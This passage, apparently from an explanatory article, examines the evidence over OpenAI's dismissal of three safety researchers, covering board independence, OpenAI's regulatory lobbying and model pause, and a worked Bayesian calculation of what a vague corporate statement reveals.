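These points about the board's independence are fair, but they don't explain why OpenAI chose Christiano. The agreement called for an extra director, and the company could have picked somebody who had never said anything alarming about AI. Christiano has also continued to speak publicly about the risks. In November he warned on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast about how soon AI might become capable of doing all remote work or overthrowing governments, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*. Still, the other directors can easily outvote one member of an 11-person board, and his presence doesn't show whether managers treated Korbak fairly.

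OpenAI has also asked for stricter laws. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, it wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to propose adding shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53. On 14 September, Altman called for federal regulation and for government help with an international treaty to slow AI development. The same day, *Fortune* published the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI was breaking the existing law. A proposed law requires nothing of OpenAI until it passes, but OpenAI could have published the missing tiers that week.

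Holding back a model is better evidence because it costs money. OpenAI's model pause was still in place in late October, but Mowshowitz reports that the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol by 19 November. So either the pause had ended or it did not cover those models.

### How much the vague statement tells a reader

OpenAI's refusal to give details is only weak evidence of guilt, though some readers took it as a sign of guilt. A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how weak it is.

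Suppose a reader initially thinks a dismissal is equally likely to be justified or retaliatory. The reader expects a company to issue a vague statement after 70% of justified dismissals, since employers have ordinary reasons to keep quiet, and after 90% of retaliatory ones. In 200 such disputes, 100 of each kind, the justified dismissals would produce 70 vague statements and the retaliatory ones 90. Retaliation accounts for 90 of those 160 statements, so a vague statement raises the reader's estimate of retaliation from 50% to about 56%.

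Readers would have learned more from a detailed statement. In the same 200 disputes, 30 companies with good grounds give details, compared with only 10 that are retaliating. The probability of retaliation after a detailed statement is 10 in 40, or 25%. If OpenAI had good grounds, it missed a chance to persuade people by staying silent, even though its silence proves very little.

OpenAI's later vague statements added almost nothing to the evidence from its first, because a company that says little on its lawyers' advice will go on saying little. After the first statement, OpenAI made another on 9 October and commented further to *Fortune* and NPR. Applying the same calculation to all four, as if they were independent, would wrongly raise the probability to about 73%.

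Readers' prior beliefs matter much more than the statement. Someone who trusts OpenAI and starts at 20% ends at about 24% after reading it, while someone who agrees with Marcus and starts at 70% ends at 75%, so the two remain about as far apart as before. That is why an argument about three dismissals turned so quickly into one about Astra, the wiki and Altman's character.

Evidence changes a reader's view a lot when it is much more likely under one explanation than under the other. The first row of the table gives the vague statement, and each of the other two rows adds one discovery to it.

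| What the reader learns | How likely if the dismissals were justified | How likely if they were retaliation | Probability of retaliation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI issues a vague statement | 70% | 90% | 56% |
| Another employee broke the same rule and kept their job | 10% | 60% | 89% |
| A written rule from before the conduct, and messages that plainly break it | 60% | 15% | 24% |

The last row is not zero because an employer that wants to get rid of somebody may search until it finds a real breach. OpenAI might also have found a genuine violation and punished it only because the employee was already unpopular. The most useful evidence on this would be the order of events inside the company. If managers discussed dismissing Korbak before anybody had examined his messages, the violation was probably not their reason. OpenAI's account would be much more credible if dismissal was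 first mentioned after the investigators reported. Each of the three cases also needs its own evidence, since proof that Balesni shared a design would not show that Wang misused an inbox.

Who picks the evidence also matters. If OpenAI chose five messages to release, readers would wonder what was in the others. A court could order both sides to hand over everything relevant. Without a lawsuit, OpenAI could let Christiano and Kolter read the whole file and say publicly whether it supports the dismissals. They would still be judging an organisation they help to govern, but they do not sit on the company's board, and Christiano in particular would not want to lose his reputation among safety researchers.

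Balesni proposed the easiest test, which is for OpenAI to send each of the three researchers a letter stating its specific concerns. If the researchers received such letters and then refused to discuss them, suspicion would shift towards them. If OpenAI never sends the letters, that should count against the company more than its public silence does.
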